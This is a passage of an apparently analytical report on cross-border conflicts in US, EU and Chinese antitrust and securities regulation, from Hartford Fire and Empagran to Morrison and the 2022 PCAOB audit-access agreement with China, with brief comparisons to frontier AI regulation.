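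Scalia read the Restatement more faithfully than the majority did, but his balancing was not very even. Transnational Litigation Blog points out that he quoted the half of the first factor about where the activity takes place and omitted the half about substantial effects in the regulating state. He also omitted the regulating state's connection with the people its law protects. A trial judge, an appeals court and a Supreme Court justice can each apply the test with such different results that it gives a company little guidance before it acts. Scalia himself later turned against the approach.

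Pelini, in *The Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Analysis in Light of Hartford Fire Insurance Co*, objects to the ruling on practical grounds. London reinsurers reached American customers only through American insurers, so controlling the American insurers would have protected customers without offending Britain. That approach requires an American company in the arrangement that a court can reach, so it would not help against a cartel like the one in *Alcoa*, where only foreign companies had made the agreement.

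No dispute with Britain on the scale of *Laker* followed *Hartford Fire*. The decision itself can hardly explain this, since it removed most of the restraint that judges had been trying to exercise.

### Congress draws a line

Congress had already limited the Sherman Act in 1982, through the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act. Under that law, the Sherman Act applies to conduct involving foreign trade other than imports only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic trade, imports or exporters, and that effect gives rise to a Sherman Act claim. For example, the Sherman Act does not apply if American manufacturers agree to overcharge customers in Brazil and nobody in the United States is harmed.

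Congress passed the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (FTAIA) to help American exporters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FTAIA Limits Availability of U.S. Courts to Foreign Antitrust Plaintiffs* (2005). Sprigman (2005), in *Fix Prices Globally, Get Sued Locally*, says more bluntly that Congress set out to legalise export cartels. Other governments therefore got some relief from American law as a by-product, and they also had good reason to pass their own competition laws.

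The 1982 Act was unclear about cartels that overcharge customers worldwide. One appeals court rejected a suit by a Norwegian oil company that had overpaid for barges in the North Sea, while another let buyers and sellers at foreign auctions sue over a worldwide agreement on fees. The Supreme Court took up the question in a case about a cartel of mostly European vitamin manufacturers. Sprigman cites an estimate that the cartel overcharged customers by more than $8 billion worldwide. In the United States, twelve companies and thirteen individuals admitted violations and agreed to fines of over $900 million, and eleven people went to prison. Authorities in the EU, Canada, Australia and South Korea collected almost $1 billion more, and private plaintiffs in American courts recovered over $2 billion.

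Companies from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine then tried to sue in Washington on behalf of buyers outside the United States. They argued that because the cartel had raised American prices, giving American buyers a claim, foreign buyers could sue too. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by eight votes to none. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the United States could reasonably protect American customers from a foreign cartel, but he saw no good reason for it to displace Canada's or Japan's decisions about how to protect their own customers. He rejected case-by-case balancing as "too complex to prove workable" and based the rule on where the injury occurred.

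Canada, Japan and five European states had filed briefs urging this outcome. The American government also wanted it, because its prosecutors rely on cartel members who confess in return for leniency, and few companies would confess if doing so exposed them to treble damages from customers worldwide.

Breyer assumed that the foreign buyers' losses were independent of the harm in the United States, but Sprigman argues that in a global market they cannot be. Shipping cost well under 5 per cent of the price of vitamins, so if the manufacturers had raised prices only in America, buyers there could have imported cheaper vitamins from abroad. The cartel therefore had to cover the world to work anywhere. The buyers made this argument when the case went back to the appeals court in 2005. The judges found it plausible but insufficient, because the American effect had to cause the foreign loss directly.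 Sprigman is probably right about the economics, but his reading would let most victims of global cartels sue in American courts. He accepts this and would have judges decline some cases on grounds of comity, which would bring back the balancing that had already produced erratic results.

The Court's line disadvantages people in countries with weak competition law. The legal scholar Ralf Michaels, quoted on Transnational Litigation Blog, observed that the named plaintiffs came from countries without effective remedies, while the defendants and the governments that filed briefs came from richer ones. *Empagran* prevented conflict between states that already enforced competition law, but it did less to deter violations. The fines and recoveries that Sprigman lists total about $4 billion, roughly half the estimated overcharge, so the manufacturers may well have made a net profit.

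### Europe adopts the test

European governments had protested against American use of the effects test, but not all of them rejected the idea. West Germany wrote an effects rule into its competition law in 1957. In 1969 the European Commission fined Imperial Chemical Industries, the British company in the nylon case, for fixing dye prices in the European Community, which Britain had not yet joined. Britain objected that effects alone gave the Commission no jurisdiction. The European Court of Justice upheld the fine in 1972, but it relied on the company's subsidiaries inside the Community and did not decide whether effects alone were enough.

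In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the European Court of Justice again avoided deciding whether effects within the Community were enough to establish jurisdiction. The Commission had accused pulp producers based outside the Community of fixing the prices they charged customers inside it. The Court held that jurisdiction depends on where companies implement an agreement, not where they make it. Selling to European buyers at the agreed price counted as implementation, whether or not the seller had an office or agent in Europe. *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio And Others v Commission Of The European Communities* presents this as ordinary territorial jurisdiction, but the result is much the same as under an effects test for any company that sells into Europe.

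Some of the American producers belonged to an association that American law exempted from antitrust rules as an export cartel. They argued that Community law contradicted American policy. The Court answered that the American statute allowed such cartels but did not require them, so there was no contradiction. Five years later *Hartford Fire* used the same reasoning against London. (The Commission's case on the facts was weaker than its case on jurisdiction. In 1993 the Court annulled most of the decision because parallel prices did not prove collusion.)

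The implementation test works well for sellers, but it is hard to apply to a deal between two foreign companies over assets or goods that never come to Europe. This problem first arose when Gencor, a South African company, and the British company Lonrho tried to combine their platinum mines in South Africa. South Africa's competition authority raised no objection, but the Commission blocked the merger in 1996. Gencor argued that the deal concerned economic activity in another country. Unijuris' *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (2014) summarises the 1999 judgment as holding that the merger rules did not require the companies to be established in the Community or to produce anything there. The court instead applied what lawyers call the qualified effects test, asking whether the merger would have foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Community, and found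 that it would. Again, the judges saw no conflict, because South Africa had permitted the merger but had not required it.

For almost two decades the EU had two tests for jurisdiction over foreign conduct, one from a cartel case and one from a merger case, until Intel's appeal brought them together (Linklaters, 2017). In 2009 the Commission fined the American chipmaker €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position, partly through agreements with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Intel argued that it had made those agreements in China, for chips manufactured in Taiwan and sold outside the EU (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017). In 2017 the Court of Justice held that qualified effects were enough for jurisdiction, that these effects need only be probable, and that the Lenovo agreements had to be considered as part of Intel's wider strategy against its competitor AMD. The same judgment sent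 the case back to the lower court to reexamine whether Intel's rebates could restrict competition (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2017). In 2022 the lower court annulled the whole fine.

Britain resisted the effects test longest. Its Competition Act of 1998 banned anticompetitive agreements only if companies implemented them, or meant to, in the United Kingdom. In 2024 Parliament extended the ban to agreements carried out abroad that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade in Britain. China's competition law also uses an effects test.

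With so many states using the same test, few could still call it illegitimate. But the test only determines when a state may act. Its spread gave more governments a claim over the same conduct without making their rules about that conduct more alike.

### Agencies learn to consult

In September 1991 the United States and the European Commission signed an agreement on applying their competition laws. Each promised to notify the other when a case affected the other's important interests, to share information and coordinate parallel investigations, and to consider the other's interests before acting. Neither had to change its law or defer to the other. France challenged the agreement, and in 1994 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had no power to conclude it alone. The EU's member governments, acting through the Council, approved it the following year.

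The most original part was "positive comity", which goes beyond the restraint expected under ordinary comity. A government whose exporters suffer from anticompetitive conduct in another country asks that country to enforce its own law, so that the first government need not apply its law abroad. The Justice Department made such a request to the Commission in 1997, after Sabre, an American reservation system for travel agents, complained that European airlines favoured Amadeus, a competing system that they owned. The Commission investigated, brought charges against Air France in 1999, and closed the case in 2000 after the airline promised Sabre equal terms. This was a good result without an extraterritorial lawsuit, but it took three years, and governments have made very few formal requests like it since. An agency has little reason to spend staff time on another country's complaint, and the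 complainant has to trust that the agency will make an effort.

Routine contact mattered more, especially over mergers. The United States had required companies to notify large mergers in advance since 1976. The Community introduced a similar requirement in 1990, and dozens of other countries later did the same. A company planning a large merger now has to seek permission in many places and usually cannot complete the deal until the main authorities agree, so it wants them to work to similar timetables and accept similar remedies. The 1991 agreement does not let agencies exchange confidential business information without consent, but merging companies often give it because inconsistent decisions would hurt them. Cartel members have no such incentive unless they have already confessed.

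In 2001 competition authorities from 14 jurisdictions founded the International Competition Network, which now has well over a hundred members. The network cannot bind its members, but they write recommended practices together. One of the earliest asked authorities to review only those mergers with a real connection to their territory, and some countries rewrote their merger rules to match. The effect of these recommendations on the outcome of any particular case is harder to show.

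### When consultation failed

Boeing agreed in December 1996 to buy McDonnell Douglas, its only American competitor in large passenger jets. The Federal Trade Commission cleared the deal on 1 July 1997 because it thought airlines no longer saw McDonnell Douglas as a serious supplier of new planes. The European Commission was more worried about Boeing, which already had about 64 per cent of the world market and had recently signed twenty-year exclusive contracts with three American airlines. Any obstacle to the deal would have mainly benefited Europe's Airbus, as American politicians loudly pointed out, and President Clinton raised the possibility of trade retaliation.

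The two agencies had notified and consulted each other as the 1991 agreement required, but still disagreed. Boeing resolved the conflict at the end of July by promising the Commission not to enforce the exclusive contracts, among other concessions, and the Commission approved the merger. Boeing made no aircraft in the EU, but the Commission could fine it up to a tenth of its turnover and EU airlines were important customers, so it could not risk completing the deal in defiance of the Commission.

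General Electric's planned purchase of Honeywell, announced in 2000, ended worse. The Justice Department cleared it with modest conditions in May 2001. Two months later the European Commission prohibited it, the first time the Commission had blocked a merger between two American companies that American authorities had approved. The Commission feared that General Electric would sell its engines in packages with Honeywell's equipment and use its aircraft-leasing business to drive out competitors. American officials thought that cheaper packages would be good for customers. In 2005 a European court rejected the Commission's reasoning on packages but upheld the prohibition on narrower grounds.

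The two agencies broadly agreed that merger law should protect competition but disagreed about what would harm it. That disagreement was enough to stop a deal worth more than $40 billion, because two American companies cannot merge in the United States and remain separate in Europe. In merger cases, the strictest authority with real leverage therefore determines the outcome everywhere. Cartel enforcement is easier to divide between jurisdictions, since each can punish the overcharge in its own market.

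In 2002 the agencies adopted joint practices for handling mergers that both were reviewing. They still disagreed occasionally, as in 2012, when the Commission blocked a merger between the New York and Frankfurt stock exchanges that the Justice Department had been willing to allow with conditions. That disagreement caused much less of a political row.

### Vitamin C

The Chinese vitamin C case was harder to contain because it set American law against another government's economic policy. American buyers sued Chinese exporters in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting supply. China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief stating that it had required the companies to coordinate, apparently the first time the Chinese government had filed a brief of this kind in an American court. The trial judge was not convinced, because China had told the World Trade Organization that it had given up export controls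 on vitamin C, and there was evidence that the companies had agreed voluntarily. In 2013 a jury found against the exporters, and the judgment, with damages trebled, came to about $147 million.

The Second Circuit, the appeals court that had decided *Alcoa*, reversed in 2016 because it felt bound by the ministry's account of Chinese law. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in 2018. It held that American judges must give a foreign government's statement respectful consideration but may look at other evidence. In 2021 the appeals court reached the same result by two votes to one. It found a true conflict because Chinese law had required the price-fixing, then balanced the competing interests using a test much like the one in *Timberlane* and dismissed the case.

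Transnational Litigation Blog rejects this reading of *Hartford Fire*. In its view, the companies also had to show that they had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict, and they had not. If a ministry can create a true conflict by telling a court that it gave an order, then a government can easily protect its exporters, and the narrow *Hartford* definition favors governments that order the forbidden conduct over those, like Britain, that only permit it. The Second Circuit did at least examine the Chinese rules for itself the second time.

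### What made convergence possible

Shared aims did the most to contain these conflicts. By the 1990s most rich countries treated price-fixing as a serious offence, and their governments had largely stopped organising cartels like the uranium cartel that Canada and Australia had defended. This shift came from changes in economic policy, including privatisation and the European single market, and would probably have reduced conflicts whatever American judges had done. Conflicts still arose where aims differed. In *Timberlane*, Honduras let competitors divide up markets, and in the vitamin C case, China wanted orderly export prices. Both cases ended with the American court withdrawing, without agreement on a common rule.

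US and European antitrust authorities could put their agreement into practice because they used similar methods. The Justice Department revised its leniency programme for cartel members in 1993 and the European Commission adopted one in 1996, so a company that confessed in Washington had good reason to confess in Brussels as well. Merger officials on both sides defined markets, measured shares and negotiated remedies in comparable ways, so they could argue about a case in the same terms even when they reached different conclusions, as they did with General Electric.

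Exposure also became mutual. For decades American courts had judged foreign companies, while American companies had little to fear from foreign competition law. *Wood Pulp*, Boeing and General Electric changed that, and gave the US government its own reasons to want notice, consultation and restraint. Ecuador and Panama had no comparable leverage, and nobody wrote rules with their buyers in mind. Frontier AI is similarly lopsided. European rules bear heavily on American developers, but Europe has few developers of its own that American rules could affect, so any bargain would have to include other kinds of trade.

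The 1991 agreement came forty-six years after *Alcoa*, and the Court of Justice took another twenty-six to settle on qualified effects for cases like Intel's. The change in aims took up most of that time. Once the Community had its own merger system, in September 1990, Brussels and Washington took only a year to sign the agreement.

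## Securities law: retreat, accommodation and one forced settlement

For four decades American judges applied securities law to foreign dealings much as they applied antitrust law, by looking for effects in the United States, but the resulting conflicts ended differently. In 2010 the U.S. Supreme Court stopped most private lawsuits over shares bought abroad, without asking other countries for anything in return. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, exempted foreign companies from rules that clashed with their home law, and financial regulators in several countries began accepting foreign rules in place of their own. China restricted American inspectors' access to its auditors' files, and gave way only after Congress threatened to ban Chinese shares from American markets.

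### How foreign investors came to sue in New York

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids deception in connection with buying or selling securities, but it does not mention purchases abroad. According to the US Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), as late as 1967 trial judges in New York presumed that Congress legislates only for American territory and dismissed claims over foreign purchases. The Second Circuit, which had decided *Alcoa*, then abandoned that presumption in a series of cases.

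*Schoenbaum v. Firstbrook* (1968) concerned a Canadian oil company that sold some of its own shares in Canada, allegedly too cheaply because it had not yet announced an oil discovery. Its ordinary shares also traded in New York. Under the effects test, borrowed from antitrust law, the court applied section 10(b) because the Canadian sale affected the value of the shares traded in New York.

*Leasco v. Maxwell* (1972) concerned an American company's purchase in London of shares in a publisher run by Robert Maxwell. No American exchange listed the shares, but some of the alleged deception had taken place in the United States. The judges concluded that Congress would have wanted the Act to apply "if Congress had thought about the point". Later cases called this reasoning the conduct test.

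*Bersch v. Drexel Firestone* (1975) made the conduct test depend on who had lost money. An American living abroad could sue if important acts in the United States had significantly contributed to the loss. A foreigner abroad had to show that acts there had directly caused it, and mere preparation was not enough. Judge Henry Friendly, who wrote the opinion, admitted he could not point to any words in the statute or even its legislative history that compelled these conclusions.

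Friendly knew that other governments might object, but he and other judges thought the risk minimal because all countries agreed about fraud, according to Opinio Juris' *International Securities Fraud Makes Supreme Court Debut* (2010). Countries agreed that fraud was wrong, but not on how investors should recover their losses. In an American class action, one investor can sue on behalf of thousands of others who never asked him to, and the lawyers take their fee from the proceeds. Few other countries allowed anything similar. ASIL's *Morrison v. Nat’l Australia Bank Ltd* notes that some governments still worried about American litigation even after the effects test had spread.

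Lawyers called the most extreme suits "foreign-cubed": foreign investors sued a foreign company over shares they had bought on a foreign exchange. National Australia Bank faced one after buying HomeSide, a Florida company that collected mortgage payments for a fee. In 2001 the bank wrote down HomeSide's value by $450 million in July and another $1.75 billion in September. Its share price slumped. Australian shareholders alleged that HomeSide's executives had manipulated financial models in Florida and that the bank's managers had known for a year. They had bought their shares abroad, and only 1.1 per cent of the bank's shares traded in the United States, as certificates representing Australian shares, according to CCBJ's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*. (Robert Morrison, the American whose name the case bears, had already lost his own claim because he had not alleged any damages.)

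### The Supreme Court retreats

Two lower courts dismissed the suit because the conduct in Florida was not central to the fraud. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal but rejected both the conduct test and the effects test. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does. He had weighed national interests in his *Hartford Fire* dissent, but now complained that decades of guessing what Congress would have wanted had produced tests "complex in formulation and unpredictable in application".

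That did not settle the case, because the shareholders said they were complaining about deception in Florida. Scalia answered that almost every dispute with a foreign element also has some contact with the United States, so a court must identify the statute's main focus. He decided that the focus of section 10(b) was purchases and sales, not where the deception originated. The section therefore covers securities listed on American exchanges and domestic transactions in other securities. The Australians lost because they had bought their shares abroad and those shares were not listed on an American exchange.

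Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the plaintiffs in *Morrison* should lose but wanted to keep the old tests, which he thought judges had refined over decades with the tacit approval of Congress and the SEC, as Duane Morris reports. He gave the example of executives in New York who deceive an American into buying shares that trade only abroad. That investor has no claim under the new test, even though the company, the lie and the victim all have close ties to the United States. The objection is fair, because *Morrison* made the law more predictable partly by ignoring facts that most people would think important.

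In January 2010 a New York jury found the French company Vivendi liable for misleading investors. After *Morrison*, the judge threw out the claims of people who had bought their shares in Paris, and with them most of the damages. A few foreign investors turned to courts elsewhere. In 2012 a court in Amsterdam approved a settlement of about $58 million for people who had bought shares in the Swiss reinsurer Converium and whom an American court had excluded from a class action.

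Australia, Britain and France had all filed briefs urging the justices to limit the reach of American law, and they got what they wanted without offering anything in return. A court can retreat in this way on its own, without leverage over other governments or confidence in their regulators, but investors are worse off if the regulators at home turn out to be weak.

### What Congress took back

Less than a month later, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to restore part of the old law. The Act lets the SEC and federal prosecutors bring fraud cases when someone takes significant steps towards the fraud in the United States, or when conduct abroad has a foreseeable and substantial effect there. These are roughly the conduct and effects tests, but private investors cannot use them. Congress asked the SEC to study whether to extend them to private investors. The SEC reported in 2012, and Congress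 has not extended them since.

The Act was carelessly drafted. It gave courts "jurisdiction" over such cases, but *Morrison* had just held that the reach of section 10(b) is not a question of jurisdiction. Read literally, the Act let judges hear the government's foreign cases but still required them to dismiss them. In *SEC v. Scoville* (2019), the Tenth Circuit rejected that reading because Congress had plainly meant to let the government pursue such cases. Charles Scoville had sold internet advertising packages from Utah, about 90 per cent of them to people abroad, in what the SEC called a Ponzi scheme.

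Government suits cause less friction than private ones because an agency can consult its foreign counterpart before suing, or decide not to sue. A private lawyer with thousands of clients and a large potential fee has no reason to do either.

Appeals courts then had to decide what counts as an American transaction in unlisted securities. In *Absolute Activist* (2012), the Second Circuit looked to where the buyer or seller became bound to the deal, or where title passed. In 2014 it held that investors who buy on a foreign exchange cannot sue merely because the shares are also listed in New York.

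The same court limited its own rule a few months later. Hedge funds had bet against Volkswagen through contracts whose value followed its share price, and lost heavily when Porsche revealed how much of Volkswagen it controlled. The funds said they had made the contracts in the United States, but the judges dismissed their claims. Porsche had acted in Germany and had no part in the contracts, and it could otherwise have faced American law whenever two strangers bet on Volkswagen's shares. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning in a 2018 case against Toshiba, whose shares Americans had bought through certificates that banks may have created without the company's involvement. Whether American securities law applies to companies like Toshiba now depends partly on which American court hears the case.

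Online trading made it even harder to determine where a transaction took place. The *Morrison* test was designed for stock exchanges with physical premises, but Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, said that it had no headquarters anywhere. In 2024 the Second Circuit allowed American customers to sue it, partly because they had placed their orders from the United States and the exchange matched trades on cloud servers there.

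### Exemptions from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Few people dispute that American rules can apply to a foreign company that chooses to list in New York, but its own country's law may prevent it from following them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, created many such conflicts. It covered some 1,300 foreign companies and made no general exception for them.

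The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors, who choose and oversee the auditor. German law gives employees up to half the seats on a large company's supervisory board, but employees do not count as independent because the company pays them. In Germany, shareholders rather than the audit committee elect the auditor. In Japan, many companies had a separate board of statutory auditors instead of an audit committee. In October 2002, Porsche dropped its plan to list in New York, objecting that its chief executive would have to certify accounts for which German law made the whole management board responsible.

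In 2003 the SEC dealt with these clashes one at a time. Its rule lets ordinary employees sit on the audit committee where home law gives them board seats, accepts a Japanese-style board of auditors if management does not choose its members, and lets shareholders elect the auditor where their law says they must. These exemptions preserve the American rule's purpose of keeping management from controlling the people who check its accounts. The SEC later exempted foreign banks from the ban on loans to executives if their home law restricted such loans, and in 2007 it stopped requiring foreign companies that use international accounting standards to reconcile their accounts with American ones.

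Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States. A foreign auditor registering with the PCAOB may omit information that its home country's law forbids it to disclose, but it must supply the text of that law, a lawyer's opinion and an account of its attempts to obtain consent. The auditor therefore has to prove that the laws conflict. American courts have not always required such proof from companies that claim a conflict.

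The PCAOB decided in 2004 that the better a foreign regulator was, the more it would rely on that regulator for inspections. It considers whether the foreign system is adequate, independent of the accounting profession, independently funded, transparent and effective in practice. Several European countries still refused access for years, citing secrecy and privacy laws and the American ban on the PCAOB sharing confidential information in return. Congress removed that American restriction in 2010, the EU declared American oversight adequate for exchanging audit papers, and Britain reached an agreement with the PCAOB early the next year. In an account reproduced by Justia, the PCAOB describes such relationships as constructive and of great benefit to its work.

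These exemptions depend on what counts as a foreign company. Many companies that now claim them have their offices in China, are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and sell nearly all their shares in the United States. Exemptions that assume supervision at home make little sense for companies that no other market supervises. The SEC asked in June 2025 whether it should narrow the definition. Zepralka, Zaefen and Walsh (2026) examine whether this and other signals amount to a lasting change in the treatment of foreign companies.

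### Accepting another country's rules

The United States and Canada took accommodation further in 1991. Under their Multijurisdictional Disclosure System, a large Canadian company can sell shares to Americans using documents that follow Canadian disclosure rules. Canadian officials review the documents, normally without a separate SEC review. American companies have similar rights in Canada. American fraud rules still apply, so investors misled by the documents can sue in the United States. The SEC originally considered including Britain and later hoped to add other countries, but Canada remains the only partner. Its disclosure rules were already close to the American ones, and officials on both sides had worked together for years.

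The 2008 financial crisis increased the need for such arrangements. A London-based unit of the American insurer AIG had sold huge amounts of protection against defaults through contracts called swaps. When the swaps led to heavy losses, the American government committed up to $182 billion to rescue the company. Congress therefore extended its new swaps rules to activities abroad that have a direct and significant connection with American commerce. The EU was writing its own rules for the same contracts, so a swap between a New York bank and a Paris bank could fall under both the American and the European rules.

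The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, adopted substituted compliance in 2013. This means that a regulator accepts compliance with a comparable foreign rule in place of its own. The CFTC compares the rules category by category, checking whether foreign provisions with the same aim as each American requirement achieve a comparable result, even if the wording differs. It also considers how thoroughly the foreign regulator supervises firms and whether it has the power to enforce its rules. In December 2013 the CFTC accepted at least some rules from Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland.

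In 2020 the SEC, which regulates a smaller group of swaps, began accepting compliance with foreign rules in place of its own, starting with Germany's. A German bank can rely on a German rule only while it obeys that rule. If it breaks the rule, it loses the exemption and may have broken the American rule too.

Comparing results can be difficult even when both regulators want to agree. Clearing houses stand between the buyers and sellers of derivatives and collect a deposit, called margin, in case someone defaults. European law required enough margin to cover two days of price movements on futures, while American clearing houses generally covered one. But the American houses collected margin on each customer's position separately, while European ones could offset one customer's position against another's, which could reduce the total deposit.

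Suppose one day's cover for a contract is $10 and two days' cover is about $14. A European clearing house, which requires two days' cover, collects more from a single customer than an American house, which requires one. But if two customers of the same broker hold opposite positions, the American house collects $20, while a European house that offsets them may collect nothing. The CFTC and the European Commission argued over such differences for about three years before they settled in February 2016. The EU accepted the American method for customers but required American houses that wanted recognition to hold two days' cover for their members' own positions in many contracts.

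Market access mattered in that dispute too. Without recognition, European banks would have faced much higher capital charges for using American clearing houses, and that threat helped bring the negotiators together. Trust made the agreement workable afterwards, because each regulator had to leave daily supervision to the other and believe its reports.

Governments can also withdraw acceptance for reasons unrelated to the rules. In 2019 the EU used a technical judgment, its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges, as a bargaining tool in a dispute over a wider treaty with Switzerland, and let the recognition lapse. This would have required EU investment firms to trade many Swiss shares inside the EU, but Switzerland responded by forbidding EU exchanges to offer trading in Swiss shares. Because the EU's requirement applied only to shares that traded regularly in the EU, it no longer covered the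 Swiss shares, and the EU lost that trading to Zurich.

### Did strict rules drive companies away?

After 2002, many bankers and politicians thought that Sarbanes-Oxley was driving foreign companies out of New York. The figure they cited most was that 24 of the world's 25 largest share offerings in 2005 had taken place outside the United States. Other possible causes included the end of the technology boom and better capital markets in Europe and Asia, so researchers tried to isolate the law's effect.

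Strict rules can also attract companies. A company from a country with weak investor protection may list in New York to show that its managers will not steal from shareholders. Economists call this bonding. Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz, in *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* (2004), found that at the end of 1997 foreign companies with shares in the United States were worth 16.5 per cent more, relative to their assets, than other companies from the same countries. The difference was 37 per cent for those on the major American exchanges. Some of this gap presumably existed before the companies listed, because successful companies are more likely to list abroad.

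Kate Litvak studied the new costs in *The Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Non-US Companies Cross-Listed in the US* (2007). When news suggested that the Act would fully apply to foreign companies, the shares of those it covered fell compared with those of similar companies it did not cover. They rose when news suggested exemptions. Investors evidently expected the Act to cost these companies more than it helped them, at least in the short run.

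Few large companies listed elsewhere because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Regulation and Bonding* (Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan, 2008) examined new foreign listings on American and British exchanges from 1995 to 2006. After controlling for economic conditions and company characteristics, it found no change in how large companies chose between the American exchanges and London's main market. Small companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's junior market, AIM, became less likely to pick Nasdaq. *Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2009) studied listings from 1990 to 2005. It found that listings declined in both cities and that changes in the companies themselves explained the decline. It also found a value premium for listing on an American exchange in every year, but none for listing on London's main market.

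*Morrison* allowed a cleaner test of whether companies benefit from tough American law, because it suddenly reduced their exposure to lawsuits. If investors valued that exposure, share prices should have fallen. *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (2018), by Amir Licht and colleagues, found that the prices of foreign companies listed in the United States rose or did not change significantly. The benefit of an American listing may therefore come less from private lawsuits than from access to capital, attention from analysts, or public regulation.

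The studies agree most on the effect of company size. Compliance costs weigh more on small companies, while large ones tolerate a lot to stay in a market they value. Frontier AI developers are mostly large, but the comparison with stock listings is imperfect in one respect, because a company can raise money in London instead of New York, whereas it cannot replace European customers by selling more to Americans.

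### The Chinese audit papers

American inspectors had no such working relationship with China. Any Chinese firm that audited a company listed in New York had to register with the PCAOB and submit to inspection. Chinese rules from 2009 required audit papers for overseas listings to stay in China unless officials approved their transfer, and a 2019 revision of China's securities law barred anyone from giving securities documents to foreign parties without government permission. Chinese authorities also invoked state-secrets laws, according to DLA Piper (2022). Without Chinese government permission, an auditor in Shanghai could not obey both countries' laws and so faced a true conflict, unlike the London reinsurers in *Hartford Fire*.

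The SEC first put pressure on the auditors. In 2011 Deloitte's Shanghai firm refused to hand over papers on Longtop, a software company accused of fraud, because it feared prosecution in China. In 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against Deloitte and the Chinese affiliates of four other international networks. In 2014 an administrative judge ordered four of the firms suspended for six months, reasoning that they had chosen to register in the United States while knowing about the conflict with Chinese law. They appealed, and in 2015 settled by each paying $500,000 and promising to follow agreed procedures for future requests. Enforcing the suspension would have left many Chinese companies without an auditor, and American multinationals without anyone to check their Chinese subsidiaries, but it would not have changed Chinese law.

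In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. If the PCAOB finds that a foreign authority prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms, the SEC must identify the listed companies that use those firms. If a company is identified three years in a row, the SEC must ban its shares from American trading. Davis Polk calculated in *SEC finalizes rules that may delist China-based companies* (2021) that the first bans could come in 2024. The delay gave China time to negotiate, and the threat was credible because the SEC could not waive the ban.

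The PCAOB (2021) made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, covering the registered audit firms based there. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of those firms signed audit reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion. Chinese officials had said that access required a cooperation agreement, but then took positions that prevented the two sides from completing or implementing one. By the end of 2022, the SEC had conclusively identified more than 170 companies, according to the National Law Review.

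China began to make concessions in spring 2022, when its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials must lead inspections. In April the regulator started to help with the PCAOB's requests for documents. On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement that, according to the PCAOB (2022), let inspectors choose any firm, audit or suspected violation without consulting Chinese officials, see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved in an audit. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave other reasons for leaving, but the timing suggests that Beijing preferred to keep some files from the inspectors.

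More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement. According to a fact sheet from the PCAOB (2022), they inspected KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, reviewing eight audits in total. They chose from the kinds of audit that China had previously closed to them, including those of large state-owned enterprises. Chinese authorities supplied everything without deletions and produced the witnesses on time. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding. Eight audits are a small sample for a claim of "complete access", but choosing sensitive ones made the test much harder to pass.

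The agreement worked because Chinese law banned disclosure only without permission, which officials could give. The Chinese regulator helped transfer documents to the Americans and arranged for witnesses to appear. The Chinese government could therefore say that it had approved each step, while the PCAOB could say that nothing had limited its inspectors. Neither country had to repeal its law or admit that the other's took precedence. A government whose law puts a company in this kind of conflict can end it quickly by giving consent.

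The PCAOB credits the delisting law for this outcome, and the history supports that view. Ordinary negotiations had failed for more than a decade, and Chinese authorities began to cooperate within months of the first finding. China also had reason to calm investors in 2022, after a steep fall in its technology shares, but fear of delisting was one cause of that fall, so the two explanations overlap. The threat of delisting worked without much trust between regulators, whereas inspections in Europe had depended on such trust. This leverage can decline, because Alibaba and other Chinese companies have added listings in Hong Kong, which would soften the effect of losing their New York listings.

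Because the parties do not trust each other, the PCAOB must reconsider its position at least once a year and can make a new finding whenever China obstructs it. Congress strengthened the threat in late December 2022 by shortening the period before a trading ban from three years to two. Taipei Times (2023) reported a larger second round of inspections, covering about a dozen companies. PCAOB's *All International Updates* records that the first inspection reports, in May 2023, identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, and that in November the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four individuals $7.9 million. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

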